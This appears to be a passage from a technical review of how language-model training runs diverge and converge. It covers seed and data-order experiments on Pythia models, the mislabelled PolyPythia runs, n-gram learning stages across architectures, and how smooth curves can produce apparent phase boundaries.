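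*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) examines models that receive further training on clinical text. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the token frequencies in their responses to 216 machine-translated medical prompts and those in the original model's responses. At every model size, the divergence rises mostly within about the first 2 billion training tokens, after which it levels off. The smallest models diverge most. The study merged each checkpoint's weights with another model's before testing it, so the curve doesn't directly track the training run. The measure also can't detect changes in content that leave token frequencies the same.

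The outputs can also keep changing after their distance from the starting model has plateaued, just as a person walking around a lake can stay a mile from its centre. Measuring the distance between consecutive checkpoints would show whether this is happening.

Log-likelihood vectors may reduce the computation needed to compare checkpoints on chosen prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends these vectors from plain texts to responses. It checks the KL estimates they give against direct estimates, made by having each model write a response to every prompt and averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.94, and 0.83 in a separate test with 24 models, so the method ranks pairs of models by distance fairly well.

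## Separating the effects of initialisation and data order

A seed normally sets both a run's starting weights and the order of its training text. Pythia runs with different seeds grow apart after about step 256, but the cross-seed divergence doesn't show which of the two is responsible. The third phase could therefore depend on how a model's random starting weights affect what it learns, or on which texts it happened to see first.

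### The crossed design

To separate the effects of initialisation and data order, researchers give each run one seed for its initial weights and another for its data order, and train every combination. Three seeds of each kind give nine runs, which form 36 pairs. Nine pairs share only the initial weights, nine share only the data order, and 18 share neither. Getting a pair that shares both requires training the same run twice.

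Training the same run twice may seem a waste of computing power, but the other comparisons are hard to interpret without it. The numbers in this example are invented, in nats per token:

| What the two runs share | Divergence, case A | Divergence, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and order | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Only the weights | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Only the order | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

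The first row is the floor, the divergence that appears even when nobody changes a seed. In case A, changing the order adds 0.24 to the floor, changing the weights adds 0.22, and changing both adds only 0.28. Either change is almost enough to produce the full divergence by itself, as if training amplified any early difference to about the same size. In case B, the changes add 0.06 and 0.04, and together they add 0.10. Two thirds of the divergence would then have nothing to do with seeds. A study that left out the first row couldn't tell these cases apart. (KL divergences needn't add up, so the subtraction is only a rough guide.)

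Repeating the comparison at every checkpoint gives four curves. Two runs with the same starting weights make identical predictions at step 0, so their divergence starts at zero and can only rise. The sharp convergence between steps 16 and 256 therefore can't appear in their curve, and must come from runs losing their initial random differences. If the curve for pairs that share only the weights later meets the curve for pairs that share nothing, shared starting weights no longer make predictions more alike from that step on.

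*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge et al., 2020) used an early crossed design to fine-tune BERT. The weight seed initialised only the final classification layer, because the rest of the network was already trained. The two kinds of seed affected validation scores about equally. On one task, the average standard deviation was 0.058 when aggregated over weight seeds and 0.059 when aggregated over order seeds, and the two values were similarly close on three other tasks.

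*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) crosses five weight seeds with three order seeds. Neither kind of seed affected accuracy on data like the training data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data by similar amounts. The comparison uses only three of the five weight seeds, because the range of five results tends to be wider than the range of three. Both studies measure accuracy, so they don't show how much the runs' predictions differed. A high floor could also make the two spreads nearly equal, since it would add the same variation to each.

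### The weight-seed runs that share their weights

Besides the ordinary PolyPythia seeds, van der Wal and colleagues released two sets of 160-million-parameter runs. The three "data-seed" runs were supposed to share the starting weights of the original Pythia-160M, and the three "weight-seed" runs were supposed to share its data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that the weight-seed runs do not differ in their starting weights.

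They compared the files for steps 0 and 1 with those of the original. Pythia-160M stores its weights in 148 tables, of which 98 start with fixed values and 50 with random ones. At step 0, the 50 random tables differ from the original's by about √2 times their own size, as expected for large, independent random tables, because the squared distance between two of them is about the sum of their squared sizes. Pythia's first update has a learning rate of zero, so the weights should not change between steps 0 and 1. But at step 1 all 50 tables match the original's exactly, which means something had replaced the new random weights with the old ones.

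Tang and colleagues used the padding rows of the embedding matrix to confirm that training continued from the replaced weights. These rows belong to tokens that never occur, so training shrinks them without changing their direction. From step 1 to the end of training, each row kept its direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

The runs are not exact copies of the original, however. Their weight updates between steps 1 and 2 had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, although the same weights and data should have given nearly 1. Tang and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, Adam, which bases each update on running averages of past gradients. The first gradient was apparently computed from the discarded weights, and the averages were kept when the weights were reset. For one set of parameters whose gradient they could calculate exactly, the update predicted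 by this explanation had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the observed update in all three runs.

Comparing the outputs would have revealed the fault immediately. The divergence between a weight-seed run and the original is positive at step 0 and exactly zero at step 1, which can't happen if the runs really start from different weights.

The data-seed runs do start from the original's weights, but their labels are also partly wrong. Data-seed 1 should have the same data order as ordinary seed 1, and likewise for seeds 2 and 3. But when Tang and colleagues listed the rare tokens that had not yet occurred at each early checkpoint, the lists didn't match. As a result, none of the intended pairs of released runs shares only the data order, so the crossed design is missing one of its cells. The starting weights do differ across the three ordinary-seed runs that Tang and colleagues checked, so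 the mislabelling gives no reason to doubt the cross-seed results of Fehlauer and colleagues.

To fill the gap, Tang and colleagues trained replacements with the original data order and new starting weights, two of them with the old version of the training software. They also retrained the original with its own starting weights and data order, once with the old software and once with a newer version. The newer version lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, which raised the accumulated learning rate by about 6 percent, so only the rerun with the old software is a fair test of the floor.

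### How high the floor might be

By the end of training, the weights of the mislabelled runs were about as far from the original run's weights as those of the data-seed runs, which used an entirely different data order. A wrong first update, perhaps together with differences in hardware, caused this separation in the mislabelled runs.

Different hardware can make runs diverge because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the sum back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Training on several processors adds up their gradients, so changing the number of processors changes the order of the additions. EleutherAI trained the original on 32 graphics processors,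 and Tang and colleagues used eight for their rerun.

They tested how easily a preference passes between the rerun and the original, but did not measure the KL divergence between the two. They trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on those numbers. They then checked whether the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

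| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

The floor must come from two separate training runs, so the first row, where teacher and student are copies of one finished model, does not provide it. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as in the second row. By this measure too, repeating a run produced a model about as different as changing its data order did.

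This resembles case B more than case A, at least for data order. If it also holds for outputs, much of the apparent effect of data order in cross-seed comparisons comes from the sensitivity of training to tiny disturbances. But the evidence comes from one rerun and three damaged runs, all of the same size.

The distance between weights is also a poor substitute for the distance between outputs. For example, replacing the padding rows with any other values would not change the model's predictions on ordinary text, because their tokens never appear in it. The mislabelled runs could therefore be far from the original in weights but close to it in predictions.

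The original and the three weight-seed runs form six pairs that share initial weights and data order, apart from the first update. The original and the three data-seed runs form another six pairs, which share only the initial weights. Comparing the KL divergences of the two groups at each step from 1 onwards would show whether data order adds anything to the floor, and when. This would need only the public checkpoints, but the floor would be approximate because the first update differs.

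### A study that relied on the mislabelled runs

Two months before Tang and colleagues reported the fault, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, concluded that data order may matter somewhat more than initialisation. They count a training example as influential if its update moves the weights closer to their final values. In most of the larger Pythia models, the least influential examples are often scientific and computing texts early in training and literature later.

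To test whether such patterns depend on chance, Nishida and colleagues used the released weight-seed and data-seed runs, three of each. The patterns were nearly identical across the weight-seed runs and varied a little more across the data-seed runs. However, the weight-seed runs all had the same initial weights and the same data order, although the paper describes them as varying only the weight initialisation. Comparing them therefore measured something close to the floor, the variation that remains when both are fixed, and not the effect of initialisation.

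Only a weaker claim remains, that changing the order adds a little variation to that floor. Even this claim rests mostly on one data-seed run, whose least influential examples came from a somewhat different mix of subjects. Runs with the same order also draw their examples from the same stretch of text at each step, so runs with different orders could look more varied for that reason alone. The least influential 5 percent at each interval contains only 130 texts, so the result also depends on which texts were sampled.

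The ordinary seeds, which vary both initialisation and data order, also gave broadly similar patterns, apart from the known outlier at 410M. Initialisation therefore probably doesn't change these patterns much, but its effect has yet to be compared with that of data order. Nishida and colleagues caution that distance between weights does not directly measure changes in a model's behaviour.

### Reordering the text on purpose

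Random shuffles all give roughly the same mixture of text at every stage, so a curriculum, which sorts the training examples by some property, is a much stronger test of data order. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders: by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They kept the pieces of text fixed and changed only their order, whereas PolyPythia cuts the documents differently for each seed.

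They summarised each checkpoint of the 14-million-parameter models by 14 statistics of its weights, then fitted a single hidden Markov model to all the runs. This model assigns each checkpoint to one of a small number of states. The runs went through the same sequence of states whatever the data order, but spent different amounts of time in each. Sorting by frequency kept the language models longer in the second state, while the other two curricula kept them longer in the third.

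This suggests that data order can move the boundary between two phases without removing either phase. But the result depends on summarising training coarsely, with only five states, and two runs can share a state while making quite different predictions. The curricula did affect what the models learned. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, and sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on one kind of quantifier by about 14.

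Two runs can diverge at the same step only because one learns more slowly. Suppose both pass through the same predictions, but one takes twice as long. Their divergence at step 2,000 could be large, even though the slower run will match the faster run's step-2,000 predictions at step 4,000. To distinguish a delay from a different path, one can compare each checkpoint of one run with every checkpoint of the other and take the smallest divergence. If this minimum stays near the floor for every checkpoint, the runs differ only in speed.

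Sorting also changes the mixture of sources over the course of training. In the frequency curriculum, computer code and technical questions and answers come early, medical abstracts peak near the middle, and general web pages come late. A model trained this way would presumably learn the token frequencies of code first, so it should initially move towards a different unigram distribution from a model trained on randomly ordered data. Elgaar and Amiri therefore treat their results as effects of ordering a mixed corpus, not of linguistic difficulty alone.

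Data order may also matter for the fourth phase. With random order, the loss of the smaller models improved and then worsened late in training, while a measure of saturation in their output layer rose sharply at sizes up to 160M. The sorted orders avoided that sharp rise. If saturation prevents small runs from reconverging, small models trained on the same sorted order with different weight seeds should reconverge more. Nobody seems to have tested this on output distributions.

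### Branching from a checkpoint

The crossed design shows how much data order matters over a whole run, but not when it matters. To find out when, researchers can copy a checkpoint, continue training the copies on different data orders, and compare the results. Repeating this with later checkpoints shows the step after which the order of the remaining data no longer affects the outcome.

Frankle and colleagues used this method in 2020, mainly on image classifiers. They compared the final networks by mixing their weights. If A and B are the weights of two copies and ℓ is the loss, the barrier between them is the largest value, for mixing proportions α between 0 and 1, of

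ℓ(αA + (1 − α)B) − αℓ(A) − (1 − α)ℓ(B).

For example, if the two copies have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and a model with the average of their weights has a loss of 3.1, the barrier is at least 1.0. A barrier near zero means the copies ended up in the same low-loss region. After an early unstable period, copies trained on different data orders ended up in the same region.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed the method to test whether the instability comes from the data or from training itself. They made two copies of a network, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different regions. This sensitivity faded quickly as training progressed, and a longer warm-up reduced but did not remove it.

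PolyPythia's weight-seed runs are an accidental version of this experiment. They had the same weights as the original at step 1, received one wrong update, and continued on the same data. They ended up far from the original, as we would expect if Pythia is as sensitive at the start of training as the networks that Kwok and colleagues studied. The accident also shows that branching a run requires copying the optimiser's running averages along with the weights.

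Most published branching experiments on language models concern fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but that in some cases more pre-training made a language model less stable during fine-tuning. There seems to be no published branching experiment that measures output distributions during language-model pre-training.

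Such an experiment could branch a Pythia model at steps 0, 256, 2,000 and 10,000, train two copies from each step on different data orders, and compute the KL divergence between each pair at the end of training. If the model settles on one of several ways of using context during the third phase, copies that branch at step 256 should end up much further apart than copies that branch at step 2,000.

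Copies that branch later have less time to separate, so some decline is inevitable. Two copies that branch at step 140,000 have only 3,000 steps left, at the lowest learning rate of the run, and would end up close together even if training were as sensitive as before. To allow for this, one can also train every pair for the same number of steps after branching, at the same learning rate. A decline that remains then is better evidence of a boundary.

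### How long the starting weights leave a trace

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from random weights of different overall sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the size of the initial weights, although all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data hardly reduced the gap. With Adam, the gap was 4.3 points, and a well-tuned version of plain gradient descent eliminated it.

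They found that the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten, and that for Adam the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a better one. Pythia's learning rate rises through the first 1,430 steps. If the same measure applies to Pythia and the rise is linear from zero, the first 256 steps count for only about 23 steps at the full rate, and the next 1,744 count for more than 1,200. The influence of the starting weights would then have had little time to fade by step 256, when the runs are most alike, and much more by step 2,000, when they stop growing apart.

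However, Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights, not the random draw. Two Pythia runs with different seeds start with weights of the same size, and training could erase the effect of that size while preserving other effects of the initialisation.

The transfer experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that Pythia-160M keeps traces of its starting weights until the end of training. When teacher and student had different data orders, sharing starting weights raised the proportion of students that scored above every control from 19 to 47 percent. Sharing the data order made no such difference. But when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, a preference passed between models in all four conditions, and even pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. Whether the starting weights still matter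 at the end of training therefore depends on the measure, and nobody has yet reported this for the KL divergence between predictions.

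## Comparing architectures, corpora and model sizes

The evidence for a turning point at step 256 comes only from Pythia, so it covers one architecture and one corpus. Models with a different architecture or corpus might go through different phases, or through the same phases at different steps. Testing this requires comparing models that differ in more than their seeds, so it is harder to tell which difference explains a change in the phases.

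### Changing only the architecture

Two published models with different architectures usually also differ in tokeniser, corpus, batch size and data order, and any of these could explain a difference in their phases. A controlled comparison trains every architecture with the same tokeniser and on the same sequences of text at the same steps. It also trains each architecture with several seeds, because a difference between two architectures is weak evidence that architecture matters unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same architecture.

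Michaelov and colleagues trained the Parc ("parallel architecture") models in this way. The models use one of three architectures: Pythia's transformer (160 million parameters), the state-space model Mamba (130 million) or the recurrent network RWKV (169 million). The transformer draws directly on every earlier token in the context, while Mamba and RWKV compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary and update it with each new token. All the models use Pythia's tokeniser.

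Each architecture has six runs of 4,000 steps on OpenWebText, with 73 checkpoints per run. A step covers 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a run covers 2.1 billion tokens, the same number as in Pythia's first 1,000 steps.

The seed sets both the starting weights and the data order. A Mamba run and an RWKV run with the same seed therefore train on the same text in the same order, although they can't share starting weights. At each step, the 18 runs form 153 pairs. Of these, 18 pairs differ in architecture but share a data order, 45 share an architecture but not a seed, and 90 share neither. If the runs in the first kind of pair are further apart than those in the second, architecture matters more than the seed.

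Michaelov and colleagues kept each architecture's original training settings where they could, so a difference between Mamba and Pythia could come from the settings rather than the architecture. Similarities are easier to interpret because they appear despite the different settings.

### N-gram predictions as a common yardstick

Michaelov and colleagues compared every model with the same kind of simple predictor, an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it. They could have computed the KL divergence between the Parc models directly, since these share a tokeniser, but they also wanted to include models with other tokenisers, for which per-token KL is unavailable.

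Consider the next word in "She spread butter on the". The probabilities below are invented, but their sizes are plausible.

| Predictor | Words it uses | "of" | "same" | "toast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None | 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |
| Bigram | "the" | Almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5-gram | "spread butter on the" | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.2 |

The unigram model gives "of" a high probability because the word is common overall. The bigram model gives it a low one, since "of" hardly ever follows "the", but has no information about butter. Only the 5-gram model makes "toast" likely. If a language model's probabilities for many such words correlate with the unigram probabilities at one checkpoint and with the 5-gram probabilities at a later one, the model has started to use more of the context.

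Long n-grams are often missing from even a very large corpus. When one was missing, Michaelov and colleagues used Stupid Backoff, which drops the first word of the context and multiplies the resulting score by 0.4. Suppose "spread butter on the toast" never occurs in the corpus, but "butter on the" occurs 20 times and is followed by "toast" three times. The score for "toast" is then 0.4 × 3/20, or 0.06. These scores may not add up to one, so they can't be used in a KL divergence. Michaelov and colleagues correlated the logarithms of the scores with the language models' log-probabilities.

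Their test set takes one word from each of about 78,000 sentences, none of which occurs in the training data. Using one word per sentence avoids the dependence between tokens from the same document. However, every test word must be a single token in all the vocabularies, and the sentences contain no capitalised words after the first. This excludes most names and many rare words, the kinds of text where Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs differ most.

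### Earlier evidence for n-gram stages

Chang and Bergen's four models, which approached the unigram distribution and then the bigram distribution, had different architectures. All four trained on the same mixture of books and Wikipedia articles, with the same batch size and learning rate. They ranged from 37 to 109 million parameters, so size varied along with architecture.

The bigram stage is unsurprising in the two LSTMs, which process tokens in sequence. It is more informative in the two transformers, because they learn their position embeddings from random starting values and nothing in their design favours the neighbouring token. Chang and Bergen suggest that the stages may result from the task of predicting words.

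Chang, Tu and Bergen extended this in 2024 with five runs of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the runs' predictions correlated most strongly first with unigram probabilities, then with bigram, and so on up to at least 5-grams.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* measured the KL divergence between Pythia's predictions and those of unigram and bigram models, as well as Pythia's loss on random sequences of 2,049 tokens generated from n-gram models. On unigram and bigram sequences, the loss was lowest between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The minimum came earlier for unigram sequences than for bigram ones. Different seeds gave nearly the same curves.

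In Pythia-12B, the second fall in loss on n-gram text appears mainly towards the end of each sequence, which suggests that the model picks up the statistics of the random text from earlier tokens in the sequence. Early in training, the loss is the same at every position. The second fall does not mean that the models return to predicting by frequency on ordinary text. A low loss on n-gram text can therefore have two different causes, and comparing predictions on real text avoids this ambiguity.

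This also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings about model size. In the tests on random sequences, larger models retained more of their ability to predict n-gram text than smaller ones did. On real sentences, Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further from unigram and bigram predictions. A large model could do both by using more context in ordinary text and falling back on frequencies when the context is random.

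### Results across architectures and sizes

Michaelov and colleagues analysed 1,418 model instances, each a single checkpoint of one run. About three quarters are checkpoints of Pythia models, which have from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The rest come from the Parc models and from the GPT-2 runs released by Karamcheti and colleagues, which Michaelov and colleagues call Open-GPT2.

In every architecture, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaks first, followed by the correlations with successively longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rises, the correlation with shorter ones falls. The smaller models end up almost as close to the 5-gram predictions as the larger models, but they stay closer to the unigram predictions.

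This is good evidence that the sequence of stages does not depend on the transformer architecture. It is weaker evidence that the stages begin at the same step, because the analysis uses only ten of the 73 Parc checkpoints, at steps that roughly double from 10 to 4,000. If one architecture's correlation peaked at step 60 and another's at step 110, both could appear to peak at step 80. The other 63 checkpoints are public and could be used to estimate the timing more precisely.

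The probabilities of n-grams of different lengths are correlated, so Michaelov and colleagues also fitted the regression that defines their three phases. Its three heuristics (frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity to the context) together explain up to 98 percent of the variance in a model's log-probabilities.

That figure applies only to the best-fitting models, at the point early in training when the weight on frequency peaks. The maximum ranges from 86 to 98 percent across models. A model at this stage resembles a table of word frequencies, so frequency unsurprisingly explains most of its behaviour. The fit then drops sharply as the models mature, most of all in the largest ones, though it stays above 50 percent even there.

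The timing of a peak can depend on how similarity is measured. Michaelov and colleagues computed similarity with two sets of word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. With vectors derived from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, the correlation between similarity and the models' predictions peaked at about the same time as the unigram correlation. With vectors derived from Wikipedia, it peaked later, at about the time of the trigram correlation. The Common Crawl similarities also correlate more strongly with word frequency, at 0.67 to 0.69 compared with about 0.35 for Wikipedia. Most of the difference between the two disappeared once the regression accounted for frequency and 5-gram probability, so the early peak was probably due to word frequency.

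These results don't show whether Mamba or RWKV runs with different seeds become more similar and then diverge, as Pythia runs do. The Parc checkpoints could be used to test this, because each architecture has 15 pairs of runs with a shared tokeniser. However, the runs end at the token count Pythia reaches by step 1,000, which may be too early to show any late reconvergence.

### How much a correlation of 0.93 shows

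From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step correlate at 0.93 or more, even if their architectures differ. These high correlations don't necessarily mean that the models behave almost identically, because Fehlauer and colleagues' objection to correlations applies here, particularly to the early steps.

The rise in correlation before step 80 may only reflect that the models' predictions began to vary systematically from word to word. Untrained models can correlate near zero while making nearly the same predictions, so the rise doesn't show that the architectures' predictions started far apart and then converged.

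A high correlation also leaves room for sizeable differences. If two models' log-probabilities have the same standard deviation s across words, and their correlation is r, then the difference between the models has a standard deviation of

s √(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.93, the typical difference is 0.37 times s. If s is 3 bits, that is about 1.1 bits, so the two models' probabilities for the same word would typically differ by a factor of about two. The correlation would also not reflect any constant difference in sharpness, as in the example of two unigram models at different temperatures.

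Word frequency alone can produce much of the correlation. Suppose the three heuristics explain a share h of the variance in both models, with the same weights, and the unexplained parts correlate at q. The overall correlation is then

r = h + (1 − h)q.

If h is 0.98, r is at least 0.96 even if the unexplained parts are exact opposites. A correlation of 0.93 near the peak of the unigram stage could therefore mean only that both architectures have learned which words are common.

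The same correlation is stronger evidence later in training. If h has fallen to 0.7, a correlation of 0.93 requires q to be about 0.77, so the models' predictions must also agree on much that the heuristics don't capture. Some of that agreement is inevitable because both models are learning to predict the same language, but this much would be hard to explain if the architectures were learning to use context in very different ways.

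The KL divergence between Parc runs would be a better test, because it covers the whole vocabulary and not just the word that occurred. One could compare the 18 pairs with the same seed but different architectures to the 45 pairs with the same architecture but different seeds. Michaelov and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the checkpoints they released are enough to make it.

### Aligning runs in time

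Comparing when two models enter a phase requires a common measure of training progress. Step counts are not directly comparable, because a Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens and an Open-GPT2 or Parc step covers about 0.5 million. If a Parc run passes a phase boundary at step 100 and a Pythia run passes it at step 200, the Pythia run has taken twice as many steps but trained on about eight times as many tokens.

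Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on OpenWebText generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, although they saw much less text per step. The gap is even wider when measured in tokens. This suggests that the number of updates matters more than the amount of text early in training, but learning rates and warm-ups can also differ between suites. Adding up the learning rates, as Das and colleagues did for image classifiers, may be a better way to measure training progress.

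The choice of clock can even reverse a result. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, measured how strongly models prefer correct word forms. For example, after "I love", they compared the probability of "books." with that of "book.". They describe two "turning points" in Pythia, although both are bends in the terms used here. The probabilities start to rise before about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 50, and level off between 1 and 10 billion. In OLMo-3, the levelling off comes between 10 and 100 billion tokens. (Its early checkpoints are not public, so its first bend is unknown.)

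| Clock | Pythia levels off at | OLMo-3 levels off at |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 to 10 billion | 10 to 100 billion |
| Share of all training tokens | 0.3 to 3 percent | 0.2 to 2 percent |

OLMo-3 reaches this point about ten times later than Pythia in tokens, but slightly earlier as a share of training, because it trained on 5.9 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The share of training is a poor measure of when such early changes happen, unless the planned length of the run affects the learning rate at that stage.

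Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models enters them later. The order is the same whether training is measured in steps or tokens, because all models within each family use the same batch size. Model size alone evidently doesn't determine the timing. The learning rate is a plausible further cause, since developers often choose a different one for each model size.

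Measuring training by computation would favour small models much more. The computation per training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a step of Pythia-12B takes about 170 times as much as a step of Pythia-70M. Even if the large model reached a boundary in half as many steps, it would have used about 85 times as much computation.

Another option is to match checkpoints by loss and ignore the clock altogether. Michaelov and colleagues found that the weight on frequency falls less in small models than in large ones. They suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use longer contexts. The invented numbers below show how matching by loss could test whether the small models have simply made less progress:

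| Checkpoint | Loss (bits per byte) | Weight on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, step 10,000 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Small model, end of training | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Large model, step 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Large model, end of training | 0.85 | 0.35 |

After the same number of training steps, the large model relies less on frequency than the small one. The two models rely on it equally when compared at a loss of 1.00, so the apparent effect of size reflects how far each has progressed. The larger Pythia models also show stronger late convergence between seeds, and comparing models at equal loss could test whether this has the same explanation.

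Matching checkpoints by loss can also create a difference between models that change identically over training. Suppose the weight on frequency fell steadily and was the same in both models at every step. The large model would reach a loss of 1.00 sooner, when its weight on frequency was higher, so at equal loss it would appear to rely more on frequency than the small model.

Loss is least useful for locating the unigram stage. A model of any size whose predictions exactly matched token frequencies would have a loss of 2.89 bits per byte on the Pile, according to the entropy reported in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. The unigram stage will therefore peak at a similar loss in every model, almost by definition. Late in training, the loss changes so little that a small measurement error can shift the matched checkpoint by thousands of steps. In small Pythia models,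 where the loss eventually rises, one loss value can match two checkpoints.

### Changing the corpus

Studies of different corpora measure different aspects of a model, and one of them does not measure output probabilities at all:

| Study | How the training text varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and colleagues | OpenWebText or the Pile | Probability of one word per sentence |
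| *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* | Mixtures of sources from the Pile | Probabilities of whole texts |
| Liu and colleagues | Corpora of four model families | Accuracy on tasks |

Michaelov and colleagues found the same three phases with both corpora. But the published suites also differ in batch size, and some in tokeniser, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. The closest match is between Pythia-160M and the Parc version of Pythia, which share an architecture and a tokeniser but differ by a factor of four in the number of tokens per step.

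Swapping the n-gram counts, so that models trained on OpenWebText were compared with counts from the Pile and vice versa, hardly changed the regression results. The n-gram probabilities of the test words must therefore be similar in the two corpora, at least after standardisation, which is plausible for common words in ordinary English sentences. This also means that comparing models with these probabilities is not sensitive enough to show how the corpus shapes a model's predictions.

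*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* shows a much larger effect. Small GPT-style models were trained on two versions of the Pile, one with the usual weight on code quadrupled and the other with the weight on medical research quadrupled. The first change raises the code sources' share of the training text from 18.9 to 75.6 percent. Models were trained on two separate samples of each mixture, and their log-likelihood vectors were tracked during training. On a t-SNE map, the paths for the two mixtures lie far apart, while two samples of the same mixture give similar paths. Long distances on such maps are unreliable, but the contrast is probably real given how different the mixtures are.

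These two results are compatible. Models trained on code and on medical text can both begin by learning token frequencies, but the frequencies differ. Suppose the two corpora had the unigram distributions from the earlier three-token example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). At the peak of the unigram stage, each model could match its own corpus's unigram distribution exactly, yet the KL divergence between the models would still be 0.085 nats. Comparing the models directly would therefore show a difference, even though comparing each model with its own corpus's n-grams would show that both are in the same phase.

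Liu and colleagues compared the order in which models learn 91 tasks. They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first reached 80 percent, then computed the rank correlation between the orders for each pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

The most direct test of the corpus's effect compares Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. Amber trained mainly on natural language, while Crystal's mixture includes much more code. Their orders correlate at 0.87, close to the 0.88 between Amber and each of the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. So a large change in the data had little visible effect on the order of these skills.

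The agreement depends on how one defines acquiring a skill. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model first reached 50 or 80 percent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50. They point out that a weak model can meet this standard without being able to do the task. A model whose accuracy peaks at 4 percent, for example, "acquires" the skill at 2 percent under the lower threshold. Fixed thresholds are therefore more meaningful, but they can also increase the agreement, because all the tasks that a model never masters tie for last place, and two models that fail at the same hard tasks will appear to learn them in the same order.

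Similar task scores don't show that models' output distributions go through the same phases. Two models could reach 80 percent accuracy on the same tasks in the same order while assigning quite different probabilities to ordinary text. A direct test would be to train one architecture on several corpora, with several seeds per corpus and the same tokeniser, batch size and learning rates throughout. At each step, one could then compare the KL divergence between models trained on different corpora with the divergence between models that differ only in seed. The DataDecide suite, which covers 25 corpora, may be a good starting point.

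## Deciding whether a boundary is real

Researchers have placed most of the boundaries described so far by looking at a curve and judging where it changes. The choice of axis, measure or checkpoints can produce an apparent boundary even if the model learns at a steady pace, so it makes sense to rule this out before looking for a cause.

### How a smooth curve acquires a boundary

Suppose that after t training steps, a model gives the correct next token a probability of

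p(t) = t / (t + 1000).

The curve reaches 0.5 at step 1,000, 0.91 at step 10,000 and 0.99 at step 100,000. On a linear step axis, it is steepest at step 0 and flattens from then on, so it has no inflection point (a point where a curve switches from steepening to flattening, or the reverse).

On a logarithmic step axis, the same numbers form an S-curve that is nearly flat for the first 50 steps, steepest at step 1,000, and nearly flat again after step 20,000. Someone who saw only this graph could easily report a transition at step 1,000. The curve is steepest there because its slope on this axis is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

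Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets ten tokens right in a row. If the tokens are independent and equally hard, the chance of success is p¹⁰, which is 0.001 at step 1,000, 0.39 at step 10,000 and 0.91 at step 100,000. On the logarithmic axis, the steepest point has moved to step 10,000. For an answer of k tokens, the steepest point is at step 1,000k.

| Measure | Steepest on a logarithmic axis | Steepest on a plain axis |
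|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token, p | Step 1,000 | Step 0 |
| Probability of ten tokens, p¹⁰ | Step 10,000 | Step 4,500 |
| Surprisal, −log p | At the start | At the start |

One smooth process can seem to have a transition at step 1,000, 4,500 or 10,000, or none at all, depending on how it is measured. Surprisal is the safest of these measures because the surprisal of ten tokens is ten times that of one, so the length of the answer doesn't change the shape of the curve.

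*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a phase transition as a period that contains a lasting inflection in the loss. In the example, the loss (surprisal) has no inflection on either axis, while the probability has one only on the logarithmic axis. A claim about an inflection therefore needs to name both the measure and the axis.

### What a turning point survives

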